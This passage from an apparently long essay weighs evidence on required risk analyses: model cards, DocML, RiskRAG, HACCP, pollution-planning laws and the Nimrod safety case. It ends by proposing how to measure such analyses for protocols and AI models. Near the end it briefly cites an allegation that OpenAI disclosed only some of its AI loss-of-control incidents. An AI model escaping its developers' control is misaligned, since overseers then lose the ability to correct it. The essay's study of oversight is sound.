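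The review has continued, and Stanford HAI (2024), the AI institute that awards the grants, reported more than 160 reviewed proposals in five years. In one of its examples, researchers building a decision aid for doctors promise to follow the principle of "augmenting, not replacing" the doctor's judgement, and the panel may respond to this boilerplate by asking how the tool's design puts the principle into effect.

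### Prompts in the programmer's editor

A better form may help even when nobody reviews the answers. *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation* (Bhat, Coursey and colleagues, 2022) introduces DocML, an add-on for the notebooks in which data scientists write and run code. DocML displays the model card beside the code, explains what belongs under each heading, links to good examples, and warns the author about empty sections before exporting the card.

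Bhat and colleagues randomly assigned 16 people with experience sharing models to work with or without DocML, eight in each group. Both groups learned about model cards beforehand. In one task, they chose between two models and completed the card for the one they chose. In the other, they built a new model and updated the card. Each task took about 20 minutes.

Three of the eight people with DocML wrote about ethics, including the model's use of race and ethnicity, and none of the eight without it did. If DocML made no difference, all three would be in the DocML group by chance about one time in ten, so the result is suggestive but far from conclusive. DocML didn't make the cards more accurate. Bhat and colleagues had planted three errors in the card, and the DocML group fixed 9 of a possible 24, compared with 10 in the other group.

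The sessions were short, and the DocML group was still learning to use the add-on. Reminding everyone about model cards probably also narrowed the gap between the groups. Bhat and colleagues measured what people wrote, so their result is evidence about whether prompts make an analysis more specific, but not about whether they make a model safer.

### Choosing a model with a better risk report

Rao and colleagues tested the effect of risk reports on readers. Their tool, RiskRAG, drafts a report that describes possible uses of a model, ranks the risks of each use on a chart, and suggests remedies. In the first test, 50 developers compared a RiskRAG report with the risk text from an ordinary model card. They had to write an email asking a manager to approve a model for screening job applicants. Most (74%) preferred RiskRAG. They rated its remedies 4.08 on a five-point scale and the card's 3.08.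 Their ratings of the two for ease of understanding and relevance to the task did not differ significantly.

In the second test, 115 people each chose between two AI models that described photographs and between two that turned speech into subtitles. They first chose from short descriptions. They then read about a real incident, such as a system labelling a Black couple as gorillas, along with either ordinary risk text or a RiskRAG report, and could change their choice. Three of the researchers scored the participants' written explanations.

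| Result with RiskRAG, compared with ordinary risk text | 38 developers | 40 designers | 37 media professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named more risks | Yes | Yes | No significant difference |
| Proposed more remedies | Yes | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Argued their choice better | Yes | Yes | No significant difference |
| Changed their choice after reading | 82%, against 76% | 70%, against 62% | No more often |
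| Preferred the RiskRAG report | 58% | 63% | 70% |

The differences in changed choices are small, about two developers and three designers. Rao and colleagues also report that people became less confident after reading, and that their confidence fell further with RiskRAG than with the ordinary text. They take the larger fall as a sign of more careful thought, but the difference was not significant.

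The researchers deliberately paired models of similar quality, so the test can't show whether a better report leads to a better choice. RiskRAG's reports also gave readers more risks and remedies to repeat in their explanations. Still, three quarters of the developers changed their choice after reading the ordinary version, so people don't necessarily ignore risk text. This supports the defenders of disclosure more than Ben-Shahar and Schneider, because participants got the information while they were making the decision. But they had just read about an incident, and they lost nothing by switching between two similar models.

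### Risk analysis by AI

An AI system that drafts risk analyses reduces the effort a real analysis takes (c in the author's-choice model). It also makes plausible boilerplate easier to produce, which would lower p. The net effect depends on whether the AI finds problems the human authors missed.

Rao and colleagues tested this by giving RiskRAG only the descriptions of popular models and comparing its output with the risks that developers had listed. RiskRAG draws on 649 incidents from news reports and the 2,672 model cards left after the team removed copied text. It searches for similar models, retrieves the risks on their cards, and uses a language model to sort those risks and adapt them to the model being assessed.

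Using the five most similar cards, the best version of the search recovered 71% of the risks developers had listed. Only 34% of the risks it retrieved matched the developers' lists, but a risk that isn't on a developer's list may still be real. The researchers checked the results for the ten most downloaded models and judged most of the extra risks relevant.

For Flan-T5, a Google language model, the tool added warnings about invented facts, misinformation, toxic text and malicious use. These are correct, but most would fit almost any language model. Its warnings for CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text, were much more specific. It found that accuracy falls when images are resized and that the model memorises duplicated pictures from its training data. A user could test both. The tool can fill gaps in a card with specific warnings as well as standard ones, but because it searches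 for risks that people have already described, it is unlikely to discover a new kind of failure.

Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues (2024), in *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers*, had AI review authors' checklist answers instead of writing them. At NeurIPS 2024, authors volunteered 234 papers for an assistant that checked them against the conference's checklist of standards for research and paper preparation. More than 70% of the authors who answered a survey found it useful, and 70% said they would revise their paper or checklist answers. The most common complaints were that it was inaccurate (20 of 52) or too strict (14 of 52).

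These authors had chosen to use the assistant, and their intention to revise is weaker evidence than actual revisions would be. Goldberg and colleagues found signs that the assistant had improved some papers but couldn't establish that it caused the improvements. An author can also satisfy a checklist by rewriting an answer without changing the research.

Both tests used AI systems from 2024, so they probably understate what current systems can do. A more demanding test would ask an AI system to write the security section for a protocol with a flaw that its authors had missed, such as the gap in DNSSEC's rules on wildcard signatures. The flaw would have to be newer than the system's training data, because otherwise the system might remember it. Researchers could then count the real flaws the system found and the false alarms a reviewer had to read.

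### Which features have experimental support

Specific prompts have the best support, because Bhat and colleagues assigned them at random. Stanford's experience also supports them. Several researchers there wanted more guidance than the first form gave, and one said it had amounted to asking "what do you think is wrong?" Stanford later made the form more specific and added examples. One example led a team building software to predict whether chemicals are toxic to realise that someone could use it to design poisons. Good prompts can bring up a neglected subject, but they don't make an analysis complete. In the STRIDE results, even teams with detailed checklists missed most of the threats.

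The evidence for having a reviewer who can reject a project is weaker. Stanford's panel found risks that applicants had missed, but it supported every project in its first year, so its advice may have mattered more than its power to withhold funding. That power did make everyone take part. Of the surveyed researchers whom the panel hadn't asked to revise, 37% said they would go through the review again only if required. The New York employees changed their defences without an outside reviewer, but they had their managers' support.

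None of these studies varied the timing of the analysis. At Stanford, one researcher thought the panel's comments could have changed the project, but the comments concerned data the team had already collected. In New York, the analysis improved systems that had been running for years, mostly through protections that staff could add without redesigning anything. A standards body could test timing by randomly assigning half of its new drafts to security review at the first version and the rest to review at the final round of comments, then comparing how much the protocols in each group changed.

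## Required hazard planning and measured harm

Few of the experiments on threat analysis followed participants long enough to count attacks or losses. Factories and food plants provide better evidence on the fourth test, because governments required them to write hazard plans and then recorded pounds of toxic chemicals or cases of illness.

### Comparing changes rather than totals

Researchers usually evaluate such rules with difference-in-differences, which compares the change among plants that had to plan with the change among plants that didn't. The figures in this invented example are average yearly releases per plant, in thousands of pounds.

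| Plants | Before the rule | After the rule | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had to plan | 100 | 70 | −30 |
| Didn't have to plan | 140 | 125 | −15 |

Releases fell by 30 at the plants with plans and by 15 at the plants without a rule, so difference-in-differences gives an estimated effect of 15. Attributing the whole fall of 30 to the rule would ignore the fall that happened without one, perhaps because cleaner machinery had become cheaper. Comparing the two groups only after the rule would also overstate its effect, because most of the gap of 55 existed beforehand.

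This estimate is right only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the rule. If they would have changed by the same percentage instead, the figure for the planning plants would have fallen to about 89, and the rule's effect would be about 19. Researchers can check whether the groups moved in parallel in earlier years, but not whether they would have continued to do so without the rule.

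### Pollution plans in 14 states

Massachusetts passed its toxic chemicals law in 1989, after residents of Woburn blamed pollution for a cluster of childhood leukaemia. According to *Management-Based Strategies* (Coglianese and Nash, 2006), industry negotiated a planning law because campaigners seemed likely to win bans on some chemicals. Plants must trace how toxic chemicals move through their operations, write a plan to use less of them, and report on their planning to the state. A state-authorised planner must certify each plan, but plants don't have to follow their plans or meet any target.

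*Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) compared factories in the 14 states that adopted laws requiring factories to plan in the 1990s with factories in other states. Among just over 31,000 factories, toxic releases fell more at those that had to plan. These factories were also more likely to reduce pollution at its source, by changing materials or processes. In a 2005 account of the same research, Coglianese and Nash put the extra reduction at nearly 60,000 pounds compared with similar factories elsewhere.

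In a review of *Leveraging the Private Sector*, which includes Bennear's work, Speir recounts that an early comparison seemed to show releases falling much faster in the planning states. But those states turned out to have had lower releases before their laws took effect. This undermines the simple comparison, but it doesn't show that the laws failed, since Bennear compared changes rather than levels.

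States also chose whether to pass these laws, and a state with active campaigners may have pushed its factories to cut pollution in other ways. Factories report their own releases, and only for chemicals they use above a threshold. A pound of a mild irritant counts as much as a pound of a deadly chemical, so a drop in pounds released doesn't necessarily mean less illness.

Bui and Kapon (2011), in *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior*, followed nearly 6,500 factories from 1988 to 2003 and found that state pollution-prevention programmes cut average releases by 11% to 15%. The programmes offered technical advice, teaching, grants and awards, or imposed filing fees and penalties for failing to report. Although Bui and Kapon didn't study planning requirements as such, their results bear on required analysis because most of these programmes, like required analysis, worked by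 getting information to managers without ordering them to pollute less.

Technical advice reduced releases only of chemicals that conventional rules did not already cover. Fees and penalties worked only for chemicals that regulators could easily monitor. Information also spread between factories in the same industry, including those in states without a programme. Bennear may therefore have underestimated the effect, since some of the comparison factories could have learned from the ones that planned.

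Bui and Kapon warn that other rules can distort such studies. The Clean Air Act covers chemicals that make up about half of all reported toxic releases by weight, and the official data wrongly labelled some of them. Two studies of a federal scheme that asked companies to cut 17 priority chemicals found a significant effect, and two others didn't.

Some planning programmes did little. About 300 metal-finishing firms joined a voluntary federal programme in 1998 and could show reductions since 1992, but much of the improvement came before the programme started. Coglianese and Nash conclude that such programmes' effects range from clearly positive to nonexistent. Firms without adequate incentives may "simply go through the motions", as the author's-choice model predicts for a writer who expects no penalty.

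### Hazard analysis in food plants

HACCP (Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points) is the food industry's version of a required analysis and dates from the early US space programme. A producer lists what could contaminate the food at each step, finds the steps where a control can stop it, sets a measurable limit for each, checks the limit during production, and decides in advance what to do when a check fails. For example, a cider maker might identify bacteria on fallen apples as the hazard and heating as the control, with a minimum temperature for a minimum time as the limit. If a batch falls short, the maker heats it again or throws it away.

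HACCP turns the hazard analysis into a routine measurement, such as a temperature reading, so a producer can learn the same day that a control has failed. The security section of a technical standard has no equivalent measurement.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) required HACCP for seafood in 1995 and for juice in 2001, and the Department of Agriculture required it for meat and poultry in 1996. Minor and Parrett (2017), in *The economic impact of the Food and Drug Administration’s Final Juice HACCP*, used federal records of foodborne illness from 1998 to 2008 and a difference-in-differences comparison. They estimated that the juice rule prevented 462 to 508 illnesses a year and judged that its benefits compared favourably with its cost.

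This is the most direct evidence that a required analysis reduced harm, since it measures illnesses. But the juice rule also set a performance standard, which requires most processors to reduce the dangerous bacteria that juice could contain by a factor of at least 100,000. Processors who treat only the surface of citrus fruit must also test their juice for bacteria. The Mercatus Center's *Federal Regulation of Food Safety* objects, "The solution was not HACCP, it was pasteurization." If so, simply ordering processors to heat the juice would have prevented most of the same illnesses.

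Other changes came at about the same time. After a 1996 outbreak of a dangerous strain of *E. coli*, the FDA proposed two rules together in April 1998, according to Buzby and Crutchfield, economists at the Department of Agriculture. The second rule, made final that July, required warning labels on untreated juice. Minor and Parrett's data begin in the same year. Their method removes trends that juice shared with the comparison group, but it can't separate the effect of the plans from the effects of the labels or of buyers losing trust in fresh cider. Governments also tend to act after unusually bad years, which are often followed by better ones even without a new rule.

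The Mercatus critic reports that the FDA expected the juice rule to cost $23 million a year after the first year. Dividing that by Minor and Parrett's estimate of illnesses prevented gives about $45,000 to $50,000 per illness. The rule is worth its cost if many of the illnesses are severe or if official records miss most cases. Both are plausible, because *E. coli* can cause kidney failure and many people with food poisoning never see a doctor.

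The meat and poultry rule is harder to evaluate. It combined HACCP plans with limits on salmonella and testing for *E. coli*, so a fall in illness could come from any of the three. The Department of Agriculture put the cost at $2.2 billion over 20 years, but acknowledged that it was "without the knowledge to predict the effectiveness" of the requirements.

### The Nimrod safety case

A safety case is a document in which an operator argues, with evidence, that a particular installation or vehicle is acceptably safe. Britain has required them for offshore oil rigs since the inquiry into the 1988 Piper Alpha platform fire, which killed 167 people. According to the National Academies' *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries*, the operator must satisfy the Health and Safety Executive, the British safety regulator, that it has found every hazard that could lead to a major accident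 and reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. It must also consult the workers' safety representatives and review the whole safety case at least every five years. Specific rules apply as well. For example, official guidance normally expects enough enclosed lifeboat places for 150% of the people on board.

The armed forces adopted safety cases in 2002. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The fire probably started when fuel that had escaped during in-flight refuelling touched a hot pipe. BAE Systems, a defence company, had drawn up the aircraft's safety case with the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod team, and QinetiQ acted as independent adviser.

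*The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of an official inquiry led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The safety case contained many errors and missed the key dangers. Haddon-Cave traced these failures to a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who believed this had no reason to look hard for dangers, so the work became a paperwork exercise. He concluded that a proper safety case would have prevented the accident.

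Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* adds that a suitable assessment would have identified the risks of later modifications, including the one for in-flight refuelling. The consultants' fees exceeded £3 million, so lack of money doesn't explain the failure. Their document also gave people a false sense of security and took up resources that could have gone into managing safety.

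One accident can't show how often safety cases fail. The offshore oil industry's record can't either, because major accidents are so rare that a country can go decades without one under good rules or bad ones. The National Academies concluded that systematic research on which kinds of safety regulation work is lacking.

The Ministry of Defence accepted 80 of the review's 84 recommendations, including an independent airworthiness authority and a new approach to safety cases. According to Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'*, the review called for future cases to be short, easy to understand and "home-grown", meaning that the people responsible for the equipment write them.

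### Why some programmes worked

The toxic-release and juice programmes dealt with hazards for which data already existed. The federal inventory of toxic releases began collecting data in 1988, before most of the state planning laws, so Bennear could compare each factory's releases with its earlier ones. The Nimrod's operators had only a record of 30 years without this kind of fire. They took that as proof of safety, but a rare hazard can stay hidden for that long.

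The programmes also involved someone other than the plan's author. A certified planner signed each Massachusetts plan, and FDA inspectors can check a juice maker's records against its limits. Bui and Kapon's finding about easily monitored chemicals suggests such checks matter. But the Nimrod also had an independent adviser, so an outside signature alone is not enough.

Perhaps most important, the people who wrote the plans could change the process. In a survey of about 3,200 factories, managers who adopted a formal environmental system because a customer required it reported more progress than managers without one on energy use, recycling, and leaks and spills, but not significantly more in other areas. Speir explains that staff control the first three areas directly, while reducing air and water pollution often requires investment that only head office can approve. The survey is weak evidence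 because it relied on managers' own impressions, but it fits the New York study, in which employees protected systems they ran themselves.

### Protocols and AI models

Protocol authors meet the last of these conditions only partly. They can change the protocol, but they can't make anyone install the new version or follow the advice, as QUIC showed. AI developers meet the condition much better because one company usually trains the model, chooses its safeguards and can change them within days.

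Of the outside checks, MCP's conformance tests come closest to a direct measurement like the cider maker's thermometer reading, but they miss most of what happens inside a client or a model. Outside checks on AI models are stronger under EU law than under California law.

Measuring harm is the hardest condition to meet. The AI Incident Database depends on news reports, and California's complaint alleges that OpenAI made public only some of its loss-of-control incidents. Catalogues of software flaws list known weaknesses, not successful attacks. Even a complete count of incidents would mean little without the amount of use. Ten successful attacks on a protocol with 1,000 installations is a rate of 1%, while 100 on a protocol with a million installations is 0.01%. Companies know how many requests their models and servers handle, but they often keep the totals private.

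Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, argue that this variety is a reason to choose required risk management for AI. A regulator can test an AI braking system as it would any other brake, but no single test covers a general model that people use for coding, research and drafting. Some of the harms they cite are also much easier to count than others. Police and insurers record car crashes, and researchers can divide them by miles driven. It is much harder to determine how far a social media feed contributed to one teenager's suicide. The fields where required analysis seems most suitable are therefore often those where its effect is hardest to measure, as Coglianese and Lazer implied when they recommended it for results that are difficult to monitor.

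### A study that could measure the effect

The simplest design would randomly require a threat analysis for some new protocol features and not others. Testers who didn't know which features had an analysis would then spend equal time attacking each one. Equal testing is important because authors who analyse their work will probably report more flaws, so counting only reports would make the analysis look harmful.

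Measuring the effect of a required analysis is difficult because it takes a large sample. Suppose 30% of features contain a serious flaw without a required analysis and 20% with one. A study would need about 290 features in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. MCP has approved only 46 proposals. An average of about 170 RFCs a year were published between 1969 and 2018, so at that rate the study would need every RFC from more than three years. Successful attacks are rarer than flaws, so a study that counted them would need a larger sample, about 2,300 features in each group if attackers succeeded against 2% of features without an analysis and 1% with one.

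MCP servers could supply those numbers, since there are more than 70,000 potential ones. A registry that lists servers could assign their developers at random to one of three groups:

1. No required analysis.
2. A required threat analysis that nobody reviews.
3. The same analysis, with a reviewer who can refuse to list the server.

The difference between the last two would show what the reviewer adds. The registry should assign whole companies rather than single servers, because colleagues share what they learn, as those in the factories Bui and Kapon studied did. Companies that run the AI applications could privately give an independent statistician each server's call count, so that the study could compare attacks per million calls. The study would test the effect of analyzing products built on a specification, so it would provide only indirect evidence about the specification's own security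 section.

There are too few frontier models to randomise, and developers usually release the same model everywhere, so customers in a state without a law can't serve as a comparison group. Researchers would have to compare developers before and after a law, using smaller companies outside its scope as an imperfect control. The toxic-release inventory provided a baseline for most states because it began before they required plans. California's planning and incident-reporting duties took effect on the same day, so recorded incidents may rise there simply because companies have begun to report them.

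An auditor with access to companies' internal records could get around this by applying one definition of an incident to logs from before and after the law and dividing the counts by the amount of use. The count that OpenAI gave California's investigators suggests that at least one developer has the records needed to begin.
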